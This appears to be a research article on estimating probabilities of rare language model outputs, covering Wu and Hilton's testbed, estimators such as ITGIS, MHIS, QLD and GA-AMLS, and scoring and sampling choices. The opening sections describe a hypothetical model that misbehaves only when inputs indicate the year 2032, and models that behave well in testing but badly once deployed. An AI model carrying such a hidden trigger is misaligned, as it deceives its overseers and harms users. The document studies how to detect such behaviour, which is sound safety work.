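# Choosing target outputs and input distributions when testing estimators of rare language model outputs

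## The estimation task and the testbed built for it

Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a machine learning model gives a particular output when that output is too rare to appear in any random sample of practical size. The usual way to measure a frequency is to run the model on n random inputs and count how often the output occurs. If the output's probability is far below 1/n, the count is almost always zero, so this method cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

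Such small probabilities matter partly because models are used so often. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query a model billions of times a day, even its rare worst-case behaviours will occur. Inputs also change, so an output that almost never appears in testing can become common once users bring different inputs, especially if some of them are trying to trigger it.

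The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts with the example of a powerful AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm. The usual safeguard is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that trigger the bad behaviour and developers train the model on the ones it finds. If the triggers are rare enough, the red team won't find any. The Center proposes treating the red team as a process that generates inputs, and estimating the chance that this process would ever produce a trigger. This may be possible without having found one. Suppose an action is catastrophic only when it is too large along 20 separate directions at once, and inspection of the network suggests that each of these happens on one input in a hundred. The estimate is then (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, if the 20 are independent, which is the weak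 point of the calculation.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Center's work, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves as intended until its inputs indicate that the year is 2032. Testers would struggle to forge convincing newspapers from 2032, but they could randomise the president's name and other details they cannot guess, so that a tiny fraction of the forgeries might pass as real. They could then estimate the probability of bad behaviour over the whole collection. A listener asked why the probability under an ordinary distribution should tell us about an adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same difficulty, but was not sure this was a very good answer. It is at best a partial answer, because someone still has to supply a distribution that includes the dangerous inputs, and even an accurate estimator measures only the model's behaviour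 on that distribution.

### The task

Wu and Hilton (2024) made the problem testable on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, that reflects how likely it is to come next. Chatbots usually pick the next token partly at random, favouring those with high scores. Wu and Hilton's models always output the top-scoring token, so the output depends only on the input, which is drawn at random.

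The task has three ingredients. M is the model, and M(x) is the token it outputs on input x. D is the input distribution, a formally specified probability distribution over inputs. The target t is one token from the vocabulary. An estimator has to approximate

Pr[M(x) = t], for x drawn at random from D,

which is the probability that a random input gives t a higher logit than every other token. Hilton's example of a target is "tree". There is nothing dangerous about a model that outputs "tree"; the word stands in for a catastrophe because anyone can check whether it came out on top. Wu and Hilton state the problem for any yes-or-no property of the output, and they concede that the single-token version is unrealistic, since a developer worried about one bad token could simply filter it out.

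### The testbed

The models are three transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one, two and four layers. They are tiny; large modern transformers can have over a hundred layers. Each has internal vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and was trained on web text and computer code. Wu and Hilton pair each model with eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters and jumbled Spanish, which makes 24 cells. Every distribution draws the token at each position independently of the others.

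In every cell they ran the model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token was the model's top output. They treated the fraction of inputs on which this happened as the token's true probability, and called it the reference probability. For example, a token counted 4,295 times has a reference probability of one in a million. They then picked 256 targets at random from the tokens with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, a range meant to be too low to estimate by random sampling within the estimators' budget. Two of the hexadecimal cells had only 159 and 135 tokens in that range, so they used all of them. The total is 5,926 targets.

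Each estimator can make roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, and the reference run makes about 65,536 times as many. An estimator's score depends on how close its estimate is to the reference probability. To avoid tailoring the methods to the test, Wu and Hilton developed them on four of the distributions and fixed them before trying the other four. The results were similar on both sets.

### The estimators

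Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a changed distribution D′ in which the target is more common, and correct for the change by weighting each success by D(x)/D′(x), the input's original probability divided by its new one. If D′ makes an input a thousand times likelier than D does, a success on that input counts as a thousandth of a success. The average of these weighted successes is an unbiased estimate of the target's probability under D, provided D′ gives a nonzero probability to every input that yields the target. How much the estimate varies from run to run depends on how well D′ suits the target.

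**ITGIS** (Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling) takes the model, the target and the token probabilities at each position. It draws 256 inputs and uses the gradient of the target's logit to score each possible token at each position by approximately how much the logit would rise if that token were placed there. It then multiplies each token's probability by exp(s/T), where s is the token's average score and T controls how strongly the scores change the probabilities, and rescales the results to sum to 1. ITGIS repeats this for 256 rounds, each time drawing 256 inputs from the new probabilities and refining the scores, and returns the average weighted success over all rounds. Because it adjusts each position independently, it can miss a target that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being identical.

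**MHIS** (Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling) scores whole inputs instead. Its D′ gives each input a weight of D(x) times exp(L/T), where L is the target's logit on that input, so combinations of tokens count too. MHIS can't sample from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the swap by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to their weight in the long run. The proposal step adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreak prompts. MHIS runs 32 walks at once, discards the first 1,024 steps of each, and averages over the 65,536 inputs from the next 2,048 steps. Both importance sampling methods return exactly zero if none of their inputs produces the target.

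**QLD** (Quadratic Logit Decomposition) needs no such input. It is a form of activation extrapolation, the other family of methods, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits and estimates the rare probability from the tail. QLD runs the model on 65,536 (2¹⁶) random inputs and records the activation vector just before the final step that produces the logits. It rescales these vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, finds the shortest vector that would give the target the highest logit, and splits each activation into a part along that direction and a remainder. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, treating the two as independent, which produces 2³² synthetic activations. QLD's estimate is the fraction of these in which the target has the highest logit, and sorting lets it compute that fraction without checking each pair.

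QLD's advantage over plain sampling depends on the split. In an idealised case where the two parts are independent and contribute equally, QLD needs around p^(−1/2) samples to register an event of probability p. For an event of probability 10⁻⁸, that is ten thousand samples, compared with a hundred million for plain sampling. If one part decides everything, the advantage disappears. In the real models the parts are uncorrelated but not fully independent, which biases the estimate. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. They attribute this to QLD's assumption that the parts are independent.

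**GLD**, the Gaussian logit difference, is a deliberately simple baseline. For each random input, it records the target's logit minus the highest logit, which is zero only when the target's is the highest. It then uses the mean and standard deviation of these differences to compute a tail probability from a bell-curve formula, with constants that Wu and Hilton fitted to the targets. GLD does poorly because the activations are far from bell-shaped. Wu (2025) reports in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* that more ambitious estimators, which tracked means and covariances through the network layer by layer, also did poorly for this reason. According to Hilton, QLD grew out of an attempt to model the logits as Gaussian, and splitting them in two turned out to be the useful part.

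*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) later introduced **GA-AMLS** (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting). It also starts from 65,536 recorded activations, and models them with a heavy-tailed distribution, a Student-t in each rescaled coordinate. It then takes 2,000 activations and ranks them by how close the target comes to winning. About the top 40 per cent survive, and copies of them replace the rest. Each copy then makes 900 small random moves that keep it plausible under the fitted distribution and at or above the current threshold. The method repeats this with rising thresholds until the target wins, and returns the product of the survival fractions. If 40 per cent survive each level, estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels. The answer is a probability under the fitted distribution, so errors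 in the fitted tail carry over into the estimate. GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD and three to seven times as long as the importance sampling methods.

### Two ways of scoring

Wu and Hilton score an estimate q against a reference probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The Itakura–Saito loss is zero when the estimate equals the true probability, and it depends only on their ratio. For a target with p = 10⁻⁷, an estimate ten times too high gives a loss of 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40, while an estimate ten times too low gives 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70, nearly five times as much. Squared error would be smaller for either mistake than for a 10 per cent miss on a target at 10⁻⁵, so the most common targets would determine the result. However, a zero estimate makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton pass each method's outputs through a fitted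 curve before scoring them.

Parulekar and Liu's shifted-power loss is the integral of (s − p)(s + ε)^(−α) ds from the true probability p to the estimate q. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The loss also weights each target so that the same relative error gets about the same penalty at any rarity. The exponent α sets how differently the loss treats overestimates and underestimates. At α = 1.5, it penalizes an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor about equally, and above 1.5 it penalizes the underestimate more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, it reduces to the Itakura–Saito loss.

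### The rankings

The table gives each method's average loss over the eight distributions. Lower is better, and only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Paper and loss | Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, Itakura–Saito | 1 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.70 | 2.36 | – |
| | 2 | 1.70 | 1.65 | 2.09 | 2.50 | – |
| | 4 | 1.92 | 1.48 | 2.16 | 2.48 | – |
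| Parulekar and Liu, shifted-power, α = 1.5 | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67.3 | – | 17.3 |
| | 2 | 443 | 453 | 53.7 | – | 50.8 |
| | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47.0 | – | 27.6 |
| Parulekar and Liu, shifted-power, α = 2 | 1 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.87 | – | 670 |
| | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | – | 20,500 |
| | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | – | 4,547 |

The two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, performed best in the 2024 tests, and both beat QLD on average at every model size. ITGIS did better on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, which MHIS can account for but ITGIS cannot. GLD barely improved on giving every target the same estimate, which scored between 2.49 and 2.62. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that more advanced sampling methods might have outperformed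 ITGIS and MHIS, but the team left them out because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

In Parulekar and Liu's 2026 comparison, the importance sampling methods came last. These methods often return zero for the rarest targets, and the shifted-power loss was applied to the raw estimates, without a fitted curve to reduce the effect of the zeros. The best method depended on the loss. With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS led on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer one. With α = 2, QLD led on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, which adds little to a loss that mainly penalizes underestimates. QLD also beat GA-AMLS under the Itakura–Saito loss.

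Parulekar and Liu later found and fixed a bug in the public QLD code, in the numerical tolerance of the step that finds the shortest winning vector, and they report that the fix improved QLD's results. Wu and Hilton had mentioned minor bugs in that tolerance but expected them to make no difference. Their 2024 comparison therefore probably understated QLD's performance, though the published figures don't show by how much.

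The two rankings don't really contradict each other, because the papers differ in their loss, their treatment of zeros and their QLD code. Both papers use the same three small models, the same eight distributions and the same band of probabilities, but the order of the estimators varies even within this shared material. In the 2024 results, MHIS has easily the best average on the four-layer model, yet ITGIS beats it on three of the eight distributions. It is unclear how much of either ranking would hold for other targets, distributions or models.

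## Setting the probability band and drawing targets from it

Both rankings are based on targets with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Those limits depend on how many model calls each estimator can make (65,536, or 2¹⁶) and how many inputs are in the reference run (4.3 billion, or 2³²).

### The two limits

The upper limit makes most targets too rare for plain sampling to estimate. A single success in 65,536 calls is a frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so plain sampling can only return zero or a number above the whole band. Wu writes that with this budget it would almost never give a positive estimate, which is true for most of the band but not the top. The published budget implies that a target with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁵ has a 48 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 65,536 random inputs, falling to 6 per cent at 10⁻⁶ and 0.7 per cent at 10⁻⁷. If the targets are spread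 evenly in log-probability, so that each factor-of-ten range (or decade) holds the same number of them, plain sampling would detect about 6 per cent of them.

The lower limit comes from QLD. Its estimate is a fraction of 2³² recombined pairs, so the smallest estimate above zero is 1/2³², or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A target with probability 10⁻⁹ should be the output for about four pairs if the two parts are independent. Wu gives this as the reason for the budget, which is too small for plain sampling but in theory large enough for QLD to give a nonzero estimate across the entire band.

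This limit of 1/n² for n samples comes from QLD's two-way split and doesn't apply to activation extrapolation in general. Wu notes that splitting the activations into k parts would give nᵏ recombinations. Three parts would lower the smallest possible estimate to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, but QLD could no longer use its sorting shortcut. GA-AMLS has no comparable limit because it can keep adding levels, and an importance sampling estimate can be as small as its weights.

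The reference run's resolution is also 1/2³², so a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears in it about 4.3 times on average. To move the band down by one decade at the same precision, Wu and Hilton would have needed 43 billion inputs per cell. Testing larger estimator budgets therefore takes much more compute. Doubling the budget and extending the band down to QLD's new theoretical reach would require a reference run four times as long.

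Parulekar and Liu used a second, easier band for tuning. They chose GA-AMLS's fitted distribution and the type of random move it makes on 100 random tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which plain sampling can measure with a modest number of inputs. This kept the test targets out of the tuning, and others could do the same on a model for which a 2³² reference run is impractical. However, settings chosen on more common outputs may not suit the rarest ones. A small check on 12 targets from the two-layer model's hexadecimal cell gives some idea of the size of this risk. With the heavy-tailed distribution they had chosen, one of the 12 estimates was at least a thousand times too low. None were that low with still heavier tails, and 11 were with the thin tails of a bell curve. The tuning therefore avoided a very bad option but may not have found the best one.

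### The draw

Wu and Hilton drew 256 eligible tokens per cell uniformly at random, except in two hexadecimal cells that had fewer, one in the two-layer model (159 tokens) and one in the four-layer model (135). The results for these two cells cover all the eligible tokens, while those for the other 22 cells are based on samples. Each model's overall figure averages its eight distributions equally, so a hexadecimal target in the four-layer model counts nearly twice as much as a target in any of that model's other cells.

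### How the band's width sets the scale of the scores

An Itakura–Saito loss of 1.5 means little until one knows what a method could score without looking at the target at all. Suppose a method always returns the same number c. Its average loss over targets with reference probabilities p is

mean(p)/c − mean(ln p) + ln c − 1,

which is lowest when c equals mean(p). The best constant guess therefore has a loss of

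ln(mean p) − mean(ln p).

This is zero if all the targets are equally likely, and it grows as they spread out. For targets spread evenly in log-probability over the testbed's four decades, the formula gives 2.38. It would give 0.77 for two decades and 4.28 for six. The best constant for the four-decade band is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high for three quarters of the targets, because the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates.

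Wu and Hilton's published losses for the best constant range from 1.91 to 2.99 in individual cells. Every cell uses the same band, so the differences must come mainly from how each cell's targets are distributed within it. A few common targets among many rare ones raise the loss, because they pull up the mean of p while barely changing the mean of ln p. Wu suggests reading the constant's loss as the performance of plain sampling. This is reasonable because if a method returns zero for nearly every target, its outputs barely distinguish the targets, and the curve that Wu and Hilton fit to those outputs flattens into a constant.

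ITGIS's average loss of 1.37 on the one-layer model is thus a little over half the loss from guessing a constant. In a two-decade band, the same 1.37 would be much worse than guessing. An imaginary estimator could be ten times too high on half the targets and ten times too low on the other half, at every level of rarity. Once its outputs are multiplied by the best common factor, its loss is ln 5.05, or 1.62, however wide the band is. That is well below the constant's loss over four decades but twice the constant's loss over two. In practice, over two decades, the fitted curve, which Wu gives as axᶜ + b, would flatten the estimates until they scored about as well as the constant. Many methods would then have similar scores, and their ranking would depend on small differences. A wide band separates methods better, although a method can lower its loss there partly by just telling very rare targets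 from fairly rare ones.

The constant guess is a much harder baseline to beat in Parulekar and Liu's results, because they score the raw estimates. With α = 1.5, an estimate wrong by a factor of m has a loss of 2√m + 2/√m − 4, ignoring the tiny ε. A guess of 10⁻⁷ for every target is never wrong by more than a factor of 100 inside the band, so its loss is at most 16.2 on any target and averages about 4.6 if the targets are evenly spread. The lowest average loss that Parulekar and Liu report for any model is 17.3, for GA-AMLS on the one-layer model. With α = 2, the best constant again has a loss of about 2.4, and the lowest loss in any single cell is QLD's 3.12. By this calculation from their published formula and losses, a constant guess would have had a lower average loss than every estimator in the 2026 comparison.

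The estimators may still be useful. A fixed guess has an advantage because whoever chooses it knows that every target lies in the band, which nobody would know about a real output. Wu and Hilton's fitted curve lets every method use this information, and with that fit ITGIS, MHIS and QLD all beat the fixed guess on average. The calculation does show that typical raw errors are large compared with the width of the band. A table of raw losses is easy to misread unless it also includes the loss of the fixed guess.

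### Noise in the reference probabilities

The reference probabilities are themselves estimates. If a token's true probability is p, its expected count in the reference run is 2³²p. The actual count varies around this number according to a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often a rare event occurs in many independent trials. Its standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, so the relative error is one over that square root. Parulekar and Liu give the results for the lower part of the band:

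| True probability | Expected count | Relative error of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.29 | 48% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 42.9 | 15% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% |

At 10⁻⁵ the error is only about half a per cent.

This noise gives even a perfect estimator a positive loss. If the estimator returns the true probability and the reference has a small relative error δ, the Itakura–Saito loss is about δ²/2. The average of δ² is one over the expected count k, so the average loss is about 1/(2k). That is 0.01 at a count of 50. At a count of 5 the formula gives 0.1, but the approximation is rough for such small counts and the actual loss is nearer 0.15. The shifted-power loss has the same leading term when it weights all rarities equally.

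These amounts are small compared with the estimators' errors. Averaged over the one-layer model's targets, using the published number of targets in each range of counts, the perfect estimator's loss is about 0.02, while the best real method scored 1.37. Parulekar and Liu make a similar comparison on a log₁₀ scale, where 1 means a factor of ten. The noise in the reference reaches about 0.19 for the lowest counts, while the errors of QLD and GA-AMLS have standard deviations across targets of 0.6 to 3.1. Noise of this size could change the order of two nearly tied methods, but it can't explain the large gaps between methods.

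The reliability of the reference probabilities matters more when the scoring favours the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu's loss has an optional rarity premium, γ, which multiplies each target's contribution by p^(−γ). With γ = 1, a target at 10⁻⁹ counts ten thousand times as much as one at 10⁻⁵ for the same relative error. The average then depends mostly on the targets with the least reliable references, as Parulekar and Liu warn.

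### Tokens that enter the band by luck

At the lower limit there is a further problem, because the testbed uses the same count to admit a token and to measure it. A reference probability of at least 10⁻⁹ requires a count of at least 5, since four appearances in 2³² inputs make only 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. For tokens near the limit, admission is largely a matter of luck. The Poisson distribution gives these figures:

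| True probability | Chance of a count of 5 or more | Average reference among those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7% | 2.5 times the true value |
| 10⁻⁹ | 43% | 1.45 times |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 93% | 1.05 times |

A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is selected only if it appears at least twice as often as expected, and that inflated frequency then becomes its reference probability. A perfect estimator would return 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and seem to underestimate by a factor of about 2.5, for a loss of roughly 0.6. An estimator that tends to overestimate would look better than it is.

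Astronomers call this Eddington bias. *Deep GMRT 610 MHz Observations of the ELAIS N1 Field* (2019) traces it to Eddington's 1913 work on star counts. *Deep observations of the Super-CLASS super-cluster at 325 MHz with the GMRT* (2016) explains that faint sources outnumber bright ones, so measurement noise lifts more faint sources over a survey's detection limit than it pushes bright ones below it. *X-ray spectral analyses of AGNs from the 7Ms Chandra Deep Field-South survey* (2017) offers the closest parallel to the token counts. Its sample consists of X-ray sources with at least 80 detected photons after background subtraction. Noise made the sample about ten sources too large, and a limit of 74 on the noise-free counts would have given a sample of the same size.

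How much this matters depends on how quickly the number of sources rises as they get fainter. *Spitzer Deep and Wide Legacy Mid- and Far-Infrared Number Counts* (2010) describes the rise by an exponent r, with the number of sources at brightness S proportional to S^(−r). The correction was larger at the wavelength where r was 3 than at the one where r was 1.6. It was negligible at a third wavelength, where r was about 1.45 and the measurement errors were small and symmetrical.

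For tokens, r = 1 would mean an even spread in log-probability. Parulekar and Liu list how many targets fall into each range of reference counts, with the eight distributions pooled. Dividing those numbers by the width of each range gives the targets per decade:

| Reference count | Width in decades | Targets (1, 2, 4 layers) | Targets per decade (1, 2, 4 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 0.60 | 480, 413, 417 | 800, 690, 690 |
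| 20 to 49 | 0.40 | 232, 246, 240 | 580, 620, 600 |
| 50 to 199 | 0.60 | 341, 311, 325 | 570, 520, 540 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 1.00 | 496, 465, 421 | 500, 470, 420 |
| 2,000 and above | 1.33 | 499, 516, 524 | 370, 390, 390 |

In all three models, there are more targets at lower probabilities. This makes the bias worse, because a lucky count could push more tokens above the limit than if targets were spread evenly. But the increase is gentle, corresponding to an r of roughly 1.1 to 1.3, which is lower than at any of the three infrared wavelengths.

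A correction from statistics shows what this means for the references. The largest of many noisy estimates usually overstate the quantities behind them, and *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines a remedy that Robbins first reported in 1956. For Poisson counts, the remedy needs only the number of tokens N(k) at each count k. Among tokens seen k times, the expected count averages

(k + 1) × N(k + 1)/N(k).

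If tokens are spread evenly in log-probability, N(k) is proportional to 1/k, and the formula returns exactly k. A count of 5 can come from a rarer token that was sampled more often than expected or a more common one that was sampled less often, and on average the two effects cancel. With the slopes in the table, the true probabilities of tokens seen five times average only 2 to 5 per cent below their references.

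Chance therefore puts quite a few tokens on the wrong side of the limit without shifting the whole set very far. If tokens near the limit are evenly spread at the density of the lowest range, around 55 of the one-layer model's 2,048 targets have true probabilities below 10⁻⁹. Slightly more tokens that belong in the band are missing because their counts came out too low. Testing more targets would not remove these errors. *Accounting for Source Uncertainties in Analyses of Astronomical Survey Data* stresses that analysts must model such distortions explicitly even when they have a lot of data, and perhaps especially then, because a larger sample averages away the random error and leaves the bias.

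Geneticists face a related problem, the winner's curse. When they select gene variants for strong association with a trait and estimate the effects from the same people, the estimates tend to be too high. *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* describes a correction that repeatedly divides the sample, selecting variants on one part and estimating their effects on the other. A testbed could similarly select tokens using one reference run and score them against another. Splitting the existing run in half would require no extra computation, but a token at 10⁻⁹ would have a 12 per cent chance of never appearing in the scoring half, which would make its reference probability zero and its Itakura–Saito loss infinite. A second full-length run would reduce that chance to about 1.4 per cent, but doubling the computation is hard to justify for a bias of a few per cent.

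### Minimum counts and even draws

A cheaper remedy is to demand a higher count. Parulekar and Liu repeated their main comparisons using only targets with a reference count of at least 20, and then at least 50. The number of targets and the constant's loss in this table are calculations from their figures:

| Minimum count | Lowest reference probability | Targets left | Largest relative error | Best constant's loss, even spread |
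|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5,926 | 45% | 2.38 |
| 20 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 4,616 | 22% | 1.80 |
| 50 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,898 | 14% | 1.47 |

A minimum count of 20 also keeps out most of the tokens that would get in by chance although their true probability is too low. A token with an expected count of 10, half the minimum, gets in about 0.3 per cent of the time. Under the original limit of 10⁻⁹, a token with half that probability got in 7 per cent of the time.

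The filter removes more than a fifth of the targets at the first step and a third at the second, all from the rare end that the testbed is meant to measure. It also narrows the band, which lowers the constant's loss, so scores from before and after the filter are not comparable. To keep tokens at 10⁻⁹ with an expected count of 50, the reference run would need about 50 billion inputs per cell, nearly twelve times as many.

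The filters changed one of Parulekar and Liu's results. With α = 1.5 and no rarity premium, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently once the lowest counts were removed. The change was clearest on the two-layer model, where the two methods had been roughly level. With a premium of γ = 1 or γ = 2, GA-AMLS stayed ahead after both filters, so its advantage on rare targets doesn't rely on references based on only a few appearances. Its lead in the unweighted average depends partly on how many very rare targets are in the set, which is determined by the sampling method.

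With Wu and Hilton's uniform draw, the model and the input distribution determine that mixture. The average loss then estimates how a method would do on a random token from the band, and the tester doesn't have to decide how much each level of rarity should count. But the mixture varies between cells, so a difference in loss between two input distributions may reflect only the rarity of their targets, as the spread of the constants from 1.91 to 2.99 suggests.

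An even draw would take the same number of targets from each decade, for example 64 from each of the four. The best constant would then have a loss of about 2.4 in every cell, and differences between cells would be easier to interpret. In the one-layer model, compared with the uniform draw, targets with counts below 50 would fall from 35 per cent of the set to about a quarter, and those with counts of 2,000 or more would rise from a quarter to a third. This modest change could affect whether QLD or GA-AMLS does better when their results are close, because their relative performance varies with rarity. An even draw also needs enough tokens in every decade. The four-layer hexadecimal cell has only 135 in the whole band, so at least one decade would fall well short of 64, and the tester would have to accept a smaller set or give the available targets extra weight.

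In a side study of how much estimates vary from run to run, Parulekar and Liu stratified targets by reference probability, with 24 in each of ten cells. In the three cells where GA-AMLS most often underestimated, they added the eight targets with the largest underestimates. These hand-picked failures help diagnose what goes wrong, but they would distort an average meant to rank methods.

For a new testbed, it seems better to base the headline ranking on an even draw from tokens with counts of at least 20, wherever a cell has enough of them. Tokens with counts from 5 to 19 can still be tested as a separate group, with their own average and their own constant for comparison. Their probabilities are the closest in the testbed to those that matter in practice, and they make up 417 of the four-layer model's 1,927 targets.

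## Choosing the input distributions

The four-layer model has far fewer tokens in the probability band on hexadecimal strings than on any other input distribution. A target's probability depends on the inputs as much as on the model, so the choice of input distribution indirectly determines which outputs are rare and what it takes to produce them.

### The eight distributions

Wu and Hilton define each of their eight distributions by listing the tokens allowed at each position and giving each token a probability. All inputs in a distribution have the same length, which ranges from 21 to 34 tokens across the distributions. Every input begins with a start-of-text marker.

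| Name | Random tokens | Source of the weights | Fixed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| hex | Tokens made only of the characters 0–9 and a–f | Long random hexadecimal strings | – |
| camel | A capital followed by lower-case letters, as in CamelCase names | Python code | – |
| colon | Python tokens | Python code | A colon at the end |
| if | Python tokens | Python code | "if" at the start |
| caps | Capital letters and punctuation | English text | An opening such as: He screamed: " |
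| english | English words, word pieces and punctuation | English text | – |
| spanish | Spanish words and word pieces | Spanish text | – |
| icl | Words that begin with a given letter | Word frequency | The letters, and "for" after each |

A token that makes up 2 per cent of the source text has about a 2 per cent chance of appearing at each random position. The inputs therefore contain words in roughly the same proportions as the source text, but have no grammar. For example, one of the english inputs that the Alignment Research Center published includes "School not found from cm an in one to shooting everyone".

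The last distribution, icl, is named after in-context learning, a language model's ability to continue a pattern from examples in its prompt. Its template begins "A for _ R for _ C for _" and continues through the letters of "ARC theory". It ends with one more letter and "for", and the model has to supply the next word. A random draw fills each blank with a word that starts with the right letter. It might produce this prompt:

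*A for American R for river C for copper T for table H for harp E for engine O for orchestra R for rain Y for yellow V for*

The model will usually continue with a common word such as "value", so "violin" would be a plausible rare target. Suppose that "violin" gets the top score only when the H word is "harp" and the O word is "orchestra", and that each of these words has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being drawn. The draws are independent, so the two words appear together in 1 in 100 million of the prompts with this ending, which is well inside the band.

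### Why the tokens are independent

Because the positions are independent, the probability of a whole input is a simple product,

D(x) = p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × pₖ(xₖ),

where pᵢ is the list of token probabilities at position i.

ITGIS is defined only for distributions of this form, because it adjusts the list at each position separately. If a token's probability depended on its neighbours, no position would have a single list to adjust.

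For MHIS, independence is a convenience. Its random walk moves from an input x to a changed input x′ with probability

min(1, [D(x′) exp(L(x′)/T) φ(x | x′)] / [D(x) exp(L(x)/T) φ(x′ | x)]),

where L is the target's logit and φ is the probability of proposing the move. A move changes one token at most, so nearly everything in D(x′)/D(x) cancels and leaves the new token's probability divided by the old one's. The method can also draw its proposals directly from pᵢ, reweighted by the gradient. In ordinary text, a different word in the middle of a sentence changes the probabilities of all the words after it. MHIS would have to recalculate these for every proposed swap.

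The activation methods have no such requirement. QLD and GLD need only random inputs to run through the model, and the Alignment Research Center notes that both would work unchanged on other distributions. The same is true of GA-AMLS. The restriction to independent tokens is therefore there for the importance sampling methods, although the Center was mainly interested in activation extrapolation. The restriction also reduces the computation needed for the reference run, because drawing billions of inputs from fixed lists takes almost none.

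### Correlated text

The Alignment Research Center calls independence "a pretty restrictive choice", and Hilton described it as the simple first thing to try. Parulekar and Liu kept it to compare their results with the earlier ones. They acknowledge that it leaves out natural prompts, whose tokens are correlated, and prompts that give the model instructions.

Correlation between words can greatly change the probability of an output. Suppose a model gives some output only when two particular words both appear, and each word appears in one prompt in a thousand. If the words appear independently, the output has a probability of one in a million. If the second word appears in half the prompts that contain the first, as "York" might with "New", the probability is one in two thousand, or 500 times higher. An estimate that is accurate for text with independently drawn words could therefore be useless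 for real prompts containing the same words.

The models learned from ordinary web pages and code, which contain nothing like 25 English words in random order. The rare outputs in the english cells are therefore mostly reactions to nonsense, and they may depend on the input in simpler or stranger ways than rare outputs on real text do. Neither paper compares rare outputs on the two kinds of input.

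Wu and Hilton propose using a second generative model to define the input distribution. Its outputs would read like ordinary text, and the distribution would still be formally specified because the generator gives every possible next token an exact probability. QLD, GLD and GA-AMLS would need no changes to run on these inputs. MHIS could calculate the probability of any input by running the generator over it, but would need a new way to make proposals. ITGIS would have to be redefined.

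The reference run would also need more computation. At 30 tokens per input, 2³² inputs would require generating about 130 billion tokens, although the three test models could share them. The resulting probabilities would apply to the generator's text. If the generator produces some combination of words far less often than people do, an estimate based on its output will be wrong for people's prompts by a similar factor.

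### Wide distributions

A distribution can be chosen for breadth as well as realism. To detect a model that behaves well in testing but badly once deployed, the Alignment Research Center suggests using a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. If the model would misbehave on any of those inputs, its probability of misbehaving on the wide distribution is above zero, and a good enough estimator could detect this without finding the input. Hilton's randomised newspapers from 2032 are an attempt at such a distribution.

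A wide distribution can also give an upper limit on the deployment risk. If no input is more than K times as likely in deployment as under the wide distribution D, then the probability of bad behaviour in deployment is at most K times its probability under D. For example, if K is a million and the probability under D is accurately estimated at 10⁻¹⁵, the deployment risk is at most one in a billion.

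But K grows very quickly as the distribution widens. In its essay on tail risk, the Alignment Research Center considers adding noise to the training inputs. In the limit, this makes all inputs equally likely, so the distribution includes any trigger that exists. But with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are about 10¹¹⁷ possible inputs of 25 tokens, so a single trigger would have a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁷. The english distribution has the same problem. It includes every grammatical sentence of the right length that its tokens can form, but if the words in a 25-word sentence have typical frequencies of one in a thousand, the sentence has a probability of 10⁻⁷⁵. The testbed's band stops at 10⁻⁹, so its results provide little evidence about estimators' accuracy at probabilities this low.

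The Center also points out that the triggers in a noisy distribution may be highly unrealistic and may include only a small fraction of those that a deployed system would meet. It suggests having other AI systems rewrite training inputs or try to construct triggers, and treating that whole process as the distribution. Hilton mentioned that a distribution could also be specified by a condition, such as all inputs that a given hash function turns into a long string of zeros. Nobody knows how to produce such inputs efficiently, but an estimator that analysed the model's internals might not need to produce them.

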